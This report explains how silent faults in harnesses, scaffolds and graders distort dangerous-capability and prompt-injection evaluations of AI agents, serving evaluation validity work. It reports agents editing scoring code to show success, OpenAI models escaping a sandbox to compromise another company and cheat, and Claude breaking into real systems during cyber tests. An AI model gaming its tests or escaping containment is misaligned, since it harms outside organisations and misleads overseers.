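# When tool steps fail silently: judging the validity of dangerous-capability evaluations of AI agents

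## How dangerous-capability evaluations of AI agents work

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do a specified harmful thing, such as break into a computer network or give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge among the things to test for, along with psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and development, and "unconstrained autonomy". AI developers run these evaluations on their own models, and government institutes and independent groups run them too.

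Early tests of language models mostly asked a question and graded the answer. Many current tests evaluate an *agent*, which is a language model running in software that gives it tools (a command line, a file reader, a browser) and lets it take many actions before anyone grades the result. This is closer to how someone would use the model for harm, but it also makes the score depend on many pieces of software working correctly. If one of them fails without raising an error, the agent can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, and the evaluator may take the failure as a sign that the model is safe.

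### Can it, or would it?

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) was an early paper to distinguish a model's dangerous capabilities from its propensity to cause harm. As a heuristic, it proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned (that is, it does not behave as its developers intend). The heuristic depends heavily on the capability test, because a model that could cause extreme harm counts as highly dangerous even if it has no propensity to do so.

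Tests of disposition work quite differently. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives models simulated dangerous tools and records whether they try to use them under pressure. The models often did, although they could not have carried out the same actions unaided, so a model can have the inclination to cause harm without the ability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an example of the reverse, in which a capable model with no such inclination obediently helps a malicious user. CSIS also argues that a capability test needs more than an impressive task. It considers a skill dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, so the evaluator has to specify who the attacker is and what they already have. By that standard, most test tasks are proxies for dangerous capability.

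A prompt-injection test instead measures whether an agent will follow a planted instruction against its user's wishes. The evaluator puts the instruction in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an e-mail. Some of the best-measured evidence on broken test set-ups comes from these tests. It also applies to capability tests, because the reassuring outcome in both is that nothing happened, and a broken set-up can produce that outcome by keeping the planted text or a stolen password from reaching the model.

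### One tool step, in order

Cyber evaluations are the easiest to follow because some evaluators have published their set-ups in detail. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers nine models and 71 capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles solved by attacking or taking apart a piece of software to find a hidden string, the flag. Each model attempted each task ten times, for a total of 6,390 runs. The agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated Linux machine, and had five tools: Python, a command line, two programs for taking compiled software apart, and one for submitting the flag. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe much the same set-up for Cybench, a public set of 40 such tasks.

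Four parties have a hand in every run:

- The *model* takes in text and produces text.
- The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a loop in which to act.
- The *harness* is the software that runs the evaluation: it starts the task environment, calls the agent, keeps the logs and applies the scoring.
- The *provider* is the company or service that runs the model and answers the evaluator's requests.

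Usage of these terms varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent harness" for the scaffold and "evaluation harness" for the harness. Inspect, the UK institute's open-source evaluation framework, contains both a harness and ready-made scaffolds, so the two may be parts of the same software package. Below, "harness" means the software that runs the evaluation.

A *tool step* is one cycle in which the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it and the output returns to the model. It goes like this:

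1. The scaffold assembles the messages. At the start these are a system message, which sets out the agent's role and context, and a user message with the task. On later steps the earlier messages go back in as well, though in the UK institute's set-up the model's hidden reasoning does not. The scaffold also attaches a description of each tool and the arguments it takes.
2. The provider receives the messages and turns them into one long sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), which is what the model actually processes.
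3. The model generates its output. This may contain some commentary and a request for a tool, with a name and arguments. It is only a request: as the UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Tools* explains for Inspect, the model never calls the function itself.
4. The provider sends the output back. The scaffold parses it, which means picking out the tool's name and arguments, and runs the tool, usually inside the sandbox.
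5. The scaffold trims the tool's output if it is over a set limit, adds it to the conversation as a new message, and starts again.

Sometimes the model replies without requesting a tool. A simple scaffold stops there, while the UK AI Security Institute's scaffold inserted a message urging the model to continue. Long runs raise another problem, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its *context window*). The institute's *Custom Agents* describes scaffolds that cut or summarise older messages to stay within this limit, so late in a run the model may no longer have everything that happened earlier. Most of the institute's runs contained between 100 and 800 messages, which can mean several hundred passes through the loop, each depending on the same parsing and trimming code.

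An attempt in that study ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, overran its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. At the end of a run, the harness applies a *grader*, the logic that decides the score. For a flag, the grader compares strings. For more open tasks, a good grader checks the end state of the environment and ignores the agent's own account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. An agent that lacks the skill and an agent with a broken tool leave the same end state, so such a grader gives both a zero.

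To find out why an agent failed, an evaluator needs the *transcript*, the log of the run, which contains the instructions, the model's messages, the tool calls and the tool outputs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out that success rates show how often agents fail but not why.

A score depends on the test setup as well as the model. Evaluators use the term *elicitation* for the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, better tools, more attempts or extra training. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benign test of reproducing published research results. A researcher then found grading that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", along with ambiguous instructions and tasks that were impossible to reproduce exactly. After the fixes, and with a less restrictive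 scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't break down how much each change contributed, but cyber tasks can have the same kinds of faults.

### Loud and silent failures

From here on, we use an invented example set in a *cyber range*, a simulated network that the agent must attack in stages. According to *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), such exercises require surveying the network, finding and exploiting weaknesses, gaining higher privileges, and moving from one machine to the next. Suppose the agent already controls one machine and has to reach a database on another. The designer intended the agent to get the database password from a configuration file on the first machine. The agent finds the file and tries to open it with the file-reading tool, but the tool doesn't have permission because of a mistake in the set-up.

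A well-designed tool reports its failures. Inspect's file-reading function, for example, raises a specific error when it lacks permission, and by default Inspect passes that error to the model, which can then try something else. If something unexpected happens, such as a lost connection to the sandbox, Inspect ends the run with an error. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Errors and Limits*, such runs get no score and the evaluator sees a warning.

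Suppose the tool's code catches every error and returns an empty string. Programmers may write it this way for good reason, such as to keep a long run from crashing overnight. When the model requests the file, it gets a valid reply with nothing in it, so the file appears to be empty. The model looks elsewhere, guesses some passwords and scans for another way in until it runs out of tokens. The grader finds the database untouched and records a zero, and nobody sees a warning. Because the fault is in the code, it recurs in every run, and ten zeros from ten runs look like a solid finding.

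A *silent failure* is a fault that changes what the model receives or can do, while the run continues and the harness scores it as normal. For example, a tool for reading files might return an empty reply. The task can still be possible, since an agent that also has a command line might print the file with an ordinary system command. The fault then lowers the success rate by an unknown amount, and is harder to spot than one that makes every run score zero.

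Bob (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed But Nothing Happens*, reports a real case close to the invented one, in which one model, GLM-5.1, accomplished nothing in 9 of 13 working sessions. The logs showed about 20 plausible, well-formed tool calls per session, all of which had returned empty results with no error message. Bob had at first assumed that the model wasn't good enough. This is one person's blog post about an agent's everyday work, not a safety evaluation, but widely used evaluation software has had silent faults as well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect lists a September 2026 fix for certain code-execution requests from Grok models, which the framework had "silently dropped" instead of running. It is unclear from the entry whether the fault affected any published result.

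Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a frontier model's 0% success rate over many attempts usually means a broken task, not an incapable agent. This would catch the crudest cases. The rule is good for product testing but weaker for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators deliberately include tasks they expect to be beyond current models, and a zero on those tasks is unsurprising. The UK institute's study included at least ten tasks that none of its nine models solved.

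### What "pass" means

In agent evaluations, a model passes a task by solving it. The UK institute's headline figure, Pass@k, is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in *k* attempts. For a test of cyberattack skills, this is the opposite of what passing a safety test ordinarily means, which is that the product is safe. "The model passed" could mean either that it broke into the network or that its developer may release it.

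The rest of this report describes an agent as *solving* a task or failing to solve it, except in the names of metrics. A *negative result* means the agent did not show the dangerous capability. An *inconclusive result* supports neither the presence nor the absence of that capability.

Dangerous-capability evaluations can reasonably count a task as solved after one success in *k* attempts, because an attacker who can retry needs only one success. An agent that solves a task in 75% of attempts will solve it at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and all three times with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. The second number matters to a customer who wants reliable service, but it would badly understate the danger.

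### From a score to a release decision

Developers use these results to make decisions by setting *capability thresholds* in advance. These are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict release. A developer that finds its model below the threshold can release it with ordinary protections. For a model above the threshold, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* calls for very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended.

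In practice, the question is often whether the developer can rule out the capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites 2025 warnings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that their evaluations had not let them rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities. It judges current tests in general insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and treats the worst behaviour testers find as a lower bound on the worst the model could do. A silent failure lowers that bound further, by an amount the evaluator doesn't know.

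The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. If an evaluation wrongly finds that a model has a dangerous skill, the developer pays for safeguards it doesn't need, so it has good reason to go back to the transcripts and find the error. A wrong finding that the skill is absent is welcome, so nobody has much reason to check it, and the developer releases the model with weaker safeguards than the model needs. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, it cannot withdraw them later.

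Events in 2026 have made this less hypothetical. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent under cyber evaluation had proposed a malicious code change to a real, public software project. The institute declared a security incident and terminated every run within an hour of the alert. In a larger case, OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, gained internet access and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, raised their privileges, moved across systems and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Cyber ranges are designed to measure these skills. If a broken file reader had caused such a model to receive a series of zero scores in an earlier test, its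 developer would have had a documented reason to run it under weaker containment.

CSIS also cites a timeline of the weeks before the attack. According to the timeline, OpenAI's models in training received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat, though nobody had instructed them to conduct cyber operations.

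## Where tool steps fail without an error

The file reader that returns an empty reply is one example of a silent fault. Others can occur when the harness sets up the environment, when the scaffold handles a request, and when the grader assigns the score. The table gives a typical fault at each point, the trace it leaves in the transcript, and whether it raises or lowers the score.

| Point in the run | Silent fault | Trace in the transcript | Effect on the score |
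|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Files or processes remain from an earlier run | The agent finds things that neither it nor the task designer put there | Up or down |
| Parsing the request | The scaffold drops a malformed request | No tool output follows the request, and the model may repeat it | Down |
| Running the tool | The tool returns empty or out-of-date data | Replies are blank, or conflict with what other tools show | Usually down |
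| Running the tool | A program, file or service is missing | Tool outputs contain "not found" messages, but the harness reports no error | Down |
| Returning the output | The scaffold cuts the output without a notice | Outputs keep stopping at the same length | Down |
| Continuing the loop | The run reaches a time, memory or token limit | The transcript stops while the agent is still making progress | Down |
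| Grading | The grader misreads the result | The final answer or end state doesn't fit the score | Up or down |

Faults can also arise when the provider turns the messages into tokens or generates the reply. Later sections deal with those.

### From the set-up to the grader

A harness should give every run a clean environment. If it reuses the invented cyber range after an earlier attempt, the agent may find the database password in a notes file that the earlier agent wrote, which makes the task far too easy. The earlier agent may also have crashed the database server, which makes the task impossible. Even material supplied with the task can give an agent help that the designer didn't intend. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, that found later versions of the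 code in the project's version history and used them as a shortcut to the fix.

Leftover state can also make scores erratic. In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a suspicious pattern in which an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on the same ten-point task. Such scores could come from ambiguous instructions, lucky guesses, or a task or agent that sometimes crashes.

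Next, the scaffold has to read the model's request. If the scaffold's prompt describes the wrong syntax for a tool, the model may follow the prompt and write requests that the scaffold can't parse. METR counts such a description as a bug in the agent's code. If the scaffold returns an error message, the model can correct itself, but if it discards the request, the model gets no output and no explanation. A scaffold can also discard a correct request, as Inspect did with requests from Grok.

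Out-of-date or truncated data is harder to spot in a transcript than a blank reply because it can look normal. If the range's network scanner returns saved results, the database machine may be missing from a list that otherwise seems complete. If the scaffold keeps only the first 500 lines of a file and the password is on line 900, the agent will open the right file but not see the password. The same truncation can remove the planted instruction in a prompt-injection test.

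Missing resources usually do raise an error, but sometimes the error is returned only to the model, and the harness scores the run as normal. This has happened in a cybersecurity evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, raised performance on it by 10% just by installing Python packages missing from the benchmark's default scaffold.

Limits on time and tokens are harder to classify, because every run has to end somewhere. METR lists incorrect limits as infrastructure bugs, along with a subtler problem in which an interactive session expires during the agent's long wait for the model to become free. Even a correctly set limit can mislead. One analysis of cyber evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues cite found that performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, up to 50 million, so each tenfold increase in the budget added about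 the same amount. The UK institute's transcript study stopped its runs at 2.5 million tokens, a twentieth of those 50 million. Such a budget is acceptable if the evaluator reports the result as performance within that budget, but the result would be an underestimate if reported as the model's general skill at cyberattack.

The grader is the last point where a step can fail without an error. Kirgis and colleagues, citing a post by METR, report that a scoring bug on HCAST, a suite of tasks that METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate for the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Citing a post by their co-author Kapoor, they also report that the CORE-Bench grading fault from the previous section led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. If they mean 17 percentage points, the grading fix accounts for about a third of the rise from 42% to 95%, and most of the rest would come from the better scaffold. On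 their results page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's maintainers also credit both changes, and they now consider the benchmark solved.

Both of those faults lowered the score, but grading errors can also raise it. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents exploited bugs in the scoring code or changed the code so that it reported success.

### How common the faults are, and how much they cost

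Kirgis and colleagues write that tool-use errors account for more than 50% of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. They cite the papers on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents across benchmarks. The figure is hard to interpret because the model causes some tool-use errors itself, for example by requesting a file that doesn't exist, and because a failed run that contains an error might have failed without it. Still, the figure suggests that evaluators should expect tool errors in their failed runs and check what caused them.

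In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) counted undisclosed tool faults more directly by auditing biology tools in ToolUniverse, a system that connects agents to scientific databases and programs. An agent's request passes through a *wrapper*, code that translates it for a particular database, and then through the API, the database's interface for other software. Either layer can lose information. For example, the API of BiGG Models, a database of genome-scale models, left the organism blank for one entry although the website displays it. A wrapper for ClinVar, a database of human genetic variants, discarded the field that shows which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification.

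The team sampled 63 main tools at random. A language model compared each tool's documentation, interface and bug reports, and proposed places where information might go missing. An agent then ran queries to test each one. Two authors checked 198 test cases on 15 of the tools by hand and confirmed 91 failures, or 46%. They traced 52 of these to the API and 25 to the wrapper. The most common problem was missing data or fields. The agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused authorisation, but it often failed to mention that results might be incomplete.

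The 46% isn't the chance that a tool step will fail, because Singh and colleagues looked only where they already suspected a fault, and they warn against reading it as a typical rate. They also write in one passage that they chose the 15 tools at random, and in another that they chose them because of documented candidate failures. Their definition is wider than the one used here, since it includes functions that a database's website offers but its API has never had. None of the queries tested a dangerous capability. The finding that applies to dangerous-capability evaluations is that 77 of the 91 failures were in the wrappers and APIs, which an evaluator who connects an agent to biological databases will probably take from someone else.

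Neither study measured how much repairing the fault would raise scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) comes closer, using Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of benign command-line tasks. The company noticed that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the containers, the isolated environments where the agents worked. Its system killed any container that exceeded the recommended memory, even briefly. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no limit.

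When resource limits were strictly enforced, the infrastructure error rate was 5.8%. With three times the recommended resources, it fell to 2.1%, but the change in the success rate was within what chance could explain, because most of the runs that had crashed were never on the way to a solution. Removing the limit reduced errors by another 1.6 percentage points and raised the success rate by almost 4, because the extra memory also let the agent try approaches that need a lot of it, such as installing large software packages. The score rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to the loosest. In a similar experiment on SWE-bench, with 227 problems and ten attempts at each, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

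The number of broken runs is therefore a poor guide to the number of lost successes. Anthropic recommends a limit loose enough to prevent accidental crashes but tight enough to leave the difficulty of the test unchanged, which makes sense for comparing products. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities has more reason to set a looser limit, since a serious attacker can rent a larger machine. A six-point difference would rarely change the conclusion about a model that solves half the tasks, but it matters much more for a model that solves almost none, because one or two successes can decide whether the evaluator reports the capability as present.

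### How agents respond to a broken tool

The effect of a fault also depends on what the agent does next, which may be to give up. METR describes models that stop with plenty of budget left, or assume that a very hard task must have a missing resource or a mistake in its instructions. This assumption is usually a bad habit, as METR treats it, but it's correct when the environment is broken. If an agent reports that a file appears to be missing, the evaluator should check whether it is before blaming the agent.

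The agent may instead find a workaround, such as the command line in the file-reader example. If the workaround succeeds, the grader records a success, and the only effect of the fault is that the agent uses more time and tokens.

Often no workaround exists and the agent carries on anyway. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on ordinary tool-use benchmarks. They ran three models on the tasks to find the tools that every successful run used, then removed those tools. People checked a sample of the altered tasks and confirmed that over 94% were impossible. The agents were told to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5, the best of the nine models tested, still went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks. Qwen3.5-9B, the worst, went ahead with 73.9%.

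In that study, agents could see that the tools were missing from the list. A listed tool that returns an empty reply gives an agent less evidence of a problem, so agents may continue even more often after a silent failure. This is a guess, since Cheng and colleagues did not test it.

An agent that carries on may invent the missing output, such as the probable contents of a file or a believable scan result. Whether this raises the score depends on the grader. A made-up password won't open the database in the cyber range, and a guessed flag will almost never match. But if the task is to analyse laboratory data and write a plan, and the tool that supplies the data returns nothing, a grader that reads only the plan may accept one based on invented measurements. The evaluator then records a skill that the agent did not show, which is a *false positive*.

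Memorised answers can produce false positives even with a strict grader. Cheng and colleagues found that several models gave correct answers without the tools the task required, which they take as a sign of overfitting to the benchmarks. Solutions to public capture-the-flag tasks, including the flags, are also available online, so a model could submit a flag it remembers from training without breaking into anything. METR advises evaluators to collect specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotation of an existing solution, before they exclude a high score, so that they don't discard genuine successes.

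Some of these false positives should still worry an evaluator. If a database fails and the model supplies correct hazardous information from memory, the information is as hazardous as if it had come from the database. The test then shows that the model can recall this information, but not that it could find information it hadn't memorized.

### When a restriction is missing

The faults described so far mostly take something away from the agent. METR, for example, lists accidental over-restriction of the sandbox among its infrastructure bugs. But an evaluator can also believe that a restriction is in force when it isn't, and Anthropic disclosed a fault of this kind in July 2026.

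Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag evaluations run in environments from an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. After OpenAI's disclosure of July 21, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

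A working internet connection raises no error, so nothing alerted either company for about three months. The six runs out of 141,006 are only those in which Claude broke into something. Other runs may have had the same open connection without an incident, so the figure doesn't measure the rate of misconfiguration.

Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise because of a false statement in the prompt that it could reach nothing outside it. In two of the three incidents, Claude first had trouble reaching its intended target and then looked elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't explain the trouble, which may have been another fault in the environment or just a hard task. Either way, the persistence that helps an agent work around a broken tool can also take it out of the test environment if the boundary is missing.

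An open internet connection can raise or lower an agent's score. Kirgis and colleagues cite a Cybench evaluation in which agents found the exact flags in solutions posted online, which raises the score without requiring any skill at cyberattack. But an agent that spends its run attacking the wrong company may never find the flag.

The three models also reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it, then reasoned itself back into believing it was in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. If a harness scored this run as an ordinary failure, the model would get a zero for choosing to stop, even though it might have been able to finish the task.

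Anthropic considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. It is judging its own models, however, and was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published. It is easier to accept Anthropic's practical conclusion that both companies should have tested every route to the internet before the evaluations began and monitored the logs while they ran.

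The UK AI Security Institute's incident in the same month had a different cause. Willison (2026), a blogger who covers language models, quotes the institute as saying that it deliberately included internet access in its configuration. The institute's agents used that access to do things it had not sanctioned.

### METR's three types of failure

Once evaluators find a fault, they have to decide what to do with the run. METR's 2024 guidelines propose a rule for each of three types of failure. The rules are for evaluations with two sets of tasks: a development set, which the evaluator uses to improve the agent, and a test set, which is used for the final score.

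- A *spurious failure* has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, and it isn't related to the model's underlying ability. Bugs in the agent, the task or the infrastructure always belong here, and so do refusals that a little extra training would remove. The evaluator corrects every spurious failure, including those that first appear on the test set. They can rerun the task, patch the fault and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.
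- A *real failure* has no obvious fix. The model might reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, for example, or struggle to use information from earlier in the run. The evaluator makes a good-faith effort to reduce such failures on the development set and lets any that remain on the test set stand.
- A *tradeoff* has an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix may cause problems on other tasks. One example is an agent that checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. The evaluator can treat a tradeoff as spurious and correct it on the test set. Alternatively, they can work on the most important types of failure on the development set, at least the top five, and count whatever remains on the test set as real.

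METR counts a crashed run as a success because it wants to estimate what the model could do after a moderate amount of further work, and it would rather overestimate this than underestimate it. It also wants to stop evaluators from using reruns and exclusions to make a model look safer. If the score drops significantly after an evaluator removes or repeats runs, METR treats this as evidence of gaming.

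METR described these recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or tested whether the three types are natural groups that behave as it expected. The scheme is best read as a historical proposal.

METR (2026) removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and updated another 53 when it revised the suite behind its time-horizon estimates, which express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. It generally made these changes because a description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring had errors, though 13 of the updates changed only the estimate of how long the task takes a human. METR (2025) had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist" and reported that the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. A checklist relies on the developer to answer candidly, but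 the developer may know of faults that an outside evaluator cannot see.

The 2024 division between bugs and tradeoffs is hard to apply when a browser tool misreads one website. Suppose a task depends on a page that the tool displays without its most important part, although it handles other sites correctly. METR classes this case as a tradeoff because the fix would be special code for a single site, even though its list of bugs includes tools that don't work properly. An evaluator who wrote such code for every failed task would be fitting the agent to the test, and the score would no longer predict how the agent performs on other sites.

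Under METR's second option for tradeoffs, an evaluator who improves the browser on the development set but first encounters the broken page on the test set records a real failure. That result fairly describes the agent as built, since anyone using it with the same browser tool would get stuck on the same page. But it is a poor basis for a claim about the model, because the missing part of the page never entered the model's input, and an attacker could open the page in an ordinary browser and paste in the text.

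For a dangerous-capability evaluation, METR's first option, treating the failure as spurious and correcting it on the test set, is better. Knowing how widely a fix would work helps the evaluator predict whether the same fault will affect other tasks. But to decide whether this run is evidence about the model's ability, the evaluator needs to know what the model actually received.

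## Whether the model received the test

Evaluators often know only that they put something into the test environment, and assume that the model received it. The *stimulus* is everything the test depends on the model receiving, such as instructions, files, tool outputs and planted text. *Delivery* means that the stimulus actually entered the model's input during the run. Five separate conditions lie between a designer's plan and an agent's use of a stolen password, and each can hold while the next one fails. In the invented cyber range, they look like this:

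1. *The stimulus is in the environment.* The set-up script wrote the database password into the configuration file. The agent may still have no way to get at it, because the file's permissions are wrong and none of its tools can get round them.
2. *The agent can reach it.* At least one of the agent's tools can read the file. But the agent may never open it, or the tool may return a saved copy that is older than the password.
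3. *A tool returns it.* The file reader returns the whole file. The scaffold may then cut it off before the line with the password.
4. *It enters the model's input.* The password is among the tokens that the model processes. The model may overlook it, or take it for a dummy value that some developer left behind.
5. *The model uses it.* The agent tries the password on the database.

Each condition needs its own evidence. The evaluator can look at the machine to check whether the password is in the file, and run the agent's tools from a script to check whether they can read it. The transcript usually shows what a tool returned, but some harnesses log a tool's reply before the scaffold cuts it, so the evaluator may also need a copy of the request sent to the provider. (A later section covers the exact text the model processes.) The evaluator has to infer from the agent's next actions whether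 the model used the password.

A tool's reply can differ from the model's input, and the difference is easy to miss even for people looking for it. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) turned three ordinary agent benchmarks into prompt-injection tests by swapping planted text into tool outputs, and its software set a delivery flag whenever the swap worked. One of the defences tested, CaMeL, replaces the usual agent loop with its own, and the code connecting it to the benchmark could pass along a second, structured copy of the tool's reply instead of the altered text. The flag could therefore be set in a run where the model never saw the planted instruction. In the command-line benchmark, the scaffold also kept only the beginning and end of any output over 16,000 characters, though it marked the cut.

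### An audit of an undelivered test

Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a prompt-injection benchmark and its harness. The benchmark's attack scenarios were supposed to plant a malicious instruction in an e-mail, a file or a database, and its benign scenarios checked whether defences got in the way of legitimate work. Shaw, an independent researcher, found four defects:

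- The harness inserted the planted text only if a free-text field describing the data source matched one of four fixed strings. Nobody had told the software that generated the scenarios to use those strings. In 39 of the 43 attack scenarios the field matched none of them, so the harness inserted nothing, raised no error and ran the scenario anyway. (Another passage gives the number as 38.)
- The harness recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted it to use, whatever it used the tool for. In many scenarios the user's own task required the same tool. An agent that ignored the attacker and ran the user's database query counted as compromised.
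- All the scenarios shared one small environment, which often lacked the files and e-mails that the benign tasks mentioned. The resulting "file not found" errors went down as legitimate requests that the defence had wrongly blocked. Even the set-up with no defence had a high rate of wrongful blocking, which is impossible by definition.
- The harness saved only overall percentages. Without a record of individual runs, nobody could have found the other three defects from the published results. Shaw found them by comparing the source code with the data.

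To measure the effect of the scoring rule, Shaw built a corrected harness that delivered all 43 payloads, ran two models on it, and scored the same 258 transcripts both ways. Under the old rule, which checked only the tool's name, 56 attacks succeeded (21.7%). Under the corrected rule, which also checked the arguments (for example, whether the e-mail went to the attacker's address), 3 succeeded (1.2%). All three came from GPT-5.6 Terra and seem to be one attack that succeeded in three of the four set-ups Shaw tried with that model, so the 1.2% is based on very little evidence.

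The correction for missing files was smaller. Over 282 benign runs, the rate of wrongful blocking fell from 10.3% to 6.7% once Shaw stopped blaming the defence for failures caused by faults in the environment or by models that can't use tools. Shaw had identified those models with a short probe of basic tool use.

The attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was 62.8% (27 of 43) under the old harness and zero under the corrected one. In the corrected run, Llama opened the material containing the planted instruction in 41 of the 43 scenarios and did not follow it in any of them. It also completed the benign part of the attack scenarios 72% of the time, so it was not simply failing to act. This comparison is weaker than the one between scoring rules because Shaw had no transcripts from the old harness to rescore, and instead compared an old published figure with a new run that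 used different environments and different planted text.

The benchmark reported a *higher* risk even though it failed to deliver most of its attacks. An agent can't follow an instruction it never received, so non-delivery alone should push attack success towards zero, but two other things raised it. The shared environment already contained a default payload, which Shaw calls crude, so the dozens of seemingly different attacks were mostly one attack repeated. The scoring rule also counted ordinary database queries and e-mails as attacks, whether or not the agent had read anything malicious.

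Nobody can say how much each of these contributed to the 62.8%, because the old harness kept no transcripts. Some of the 27 successes may have been real. Shaw points out that a model that resists the subtle instructions in the corrected test might still obey cruder ones, such as the default payload.

The same combination is possible in a capability test. If the cyber range never delivers the password, and the grader checks whether the agent opened the database, every run scores zero. If the grader only checks whether the agent contacted the database server, an agent that connects and then gives up gets credit for a break-in. So an evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether the stimulus was missing, or guess whether the error raised or lowered the score without knowing what the grader counts.

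The exact figures warrant caution. Shaw worked alone, and nobody appears to have replicated the audit. Outsiders can't yet check it either, because Shaw does not name the benchmark and is withholding the full attack suite and the results for individual scenarios until the archival version is public. The corrected test has five simulated tools, and its 43 attacks are too few for fine comparisons. By Shaw's calculation, detecting even a fall from 60% to 35% would take 62 attacks per condition. For a result of zero out of 43, the 95% confidence interval reaches 8.2%. The defects are easier to believe than the percentages, because a string that fails to match and a grader that ignores arguments are ordinary programming mistakes that any harness could contain.

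### Checks before the run

Shaw distinguishes between two kinds of validity, a distinction that is useful well beyond prompt injection. A scenario has *schema validity* if the software can read it, meaning that the fields are there, the file parses and the run starts. It has *measurement validity* only if the thing it claims to measure can be observed when it runs. The 39 scenarios with no payload had schema validity but not measurement validity.

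For a prompt-injection test, measurement validity requires that the planted text can reach the agent, that the environment contains what the user's task needs, and that the success condition can be triggered by the attacker's action and not by legitimate ones. Before any run, Shaw's harness rejects a set of scenarios if:

- the address given for the planted text, such as a particular file or database column, does not exist in the environment;
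- the success condition names a tool or column that does not exist, so that no agent could ever meet it;
- the planted text is in a place that the user's task would never lead the agent to read;
- the environment can't satisfy the user's task.

These apply fairly directly to the cyber range. The password file must exist on the first machine, its password must open the database, the agent must have a tool that can connect to the database, and the grader must count a break-in as success and reject anything less. An evaluator can automate all of these checks, and they take very few resources compared with hundreds of runs.

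But checks of this kind examine the scenario's description, which can be correct even when the software fails. Checking that the configuration file contains the password would not have caught a file reader without permission to open it, because that requires a live test.

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, planted misleading messages in 618 families of simulated app tasks and checked that an agent could read them. For every family, a test program opened the apps through the same interface the agent would use and confirmed that each message came back from the field where they had put it. They also ran a dummy agent, which takes no actions, on all 3,678 versions of the tasks to make sure that planting a message had not accidentally fulfilled part of the task. One scenario failed, and they removed it. In one of their early designs, a message referred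 to a group the apps did not list, so the agent could have read the request but never found the group. A cyber range can have the same problem if the configuration file gives the password but names a database server that the network can't find.

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) studies whether fake warnings, planted in documents and records from an existing benchmark, can make an agent refuse legitimate work. Each warning carried a unique marker. Before any model was tested, a script rebuilt the environment, replayed the read requests from the benchmark's own solution, and searched the tool replies for the marker. Of 63 pairs of tasks, 51 passed. In the other 12, the interface discarded the free text containing the warning. The retail-orders environment, for example, accepts only a fixed set of fields and silently drops the rest.

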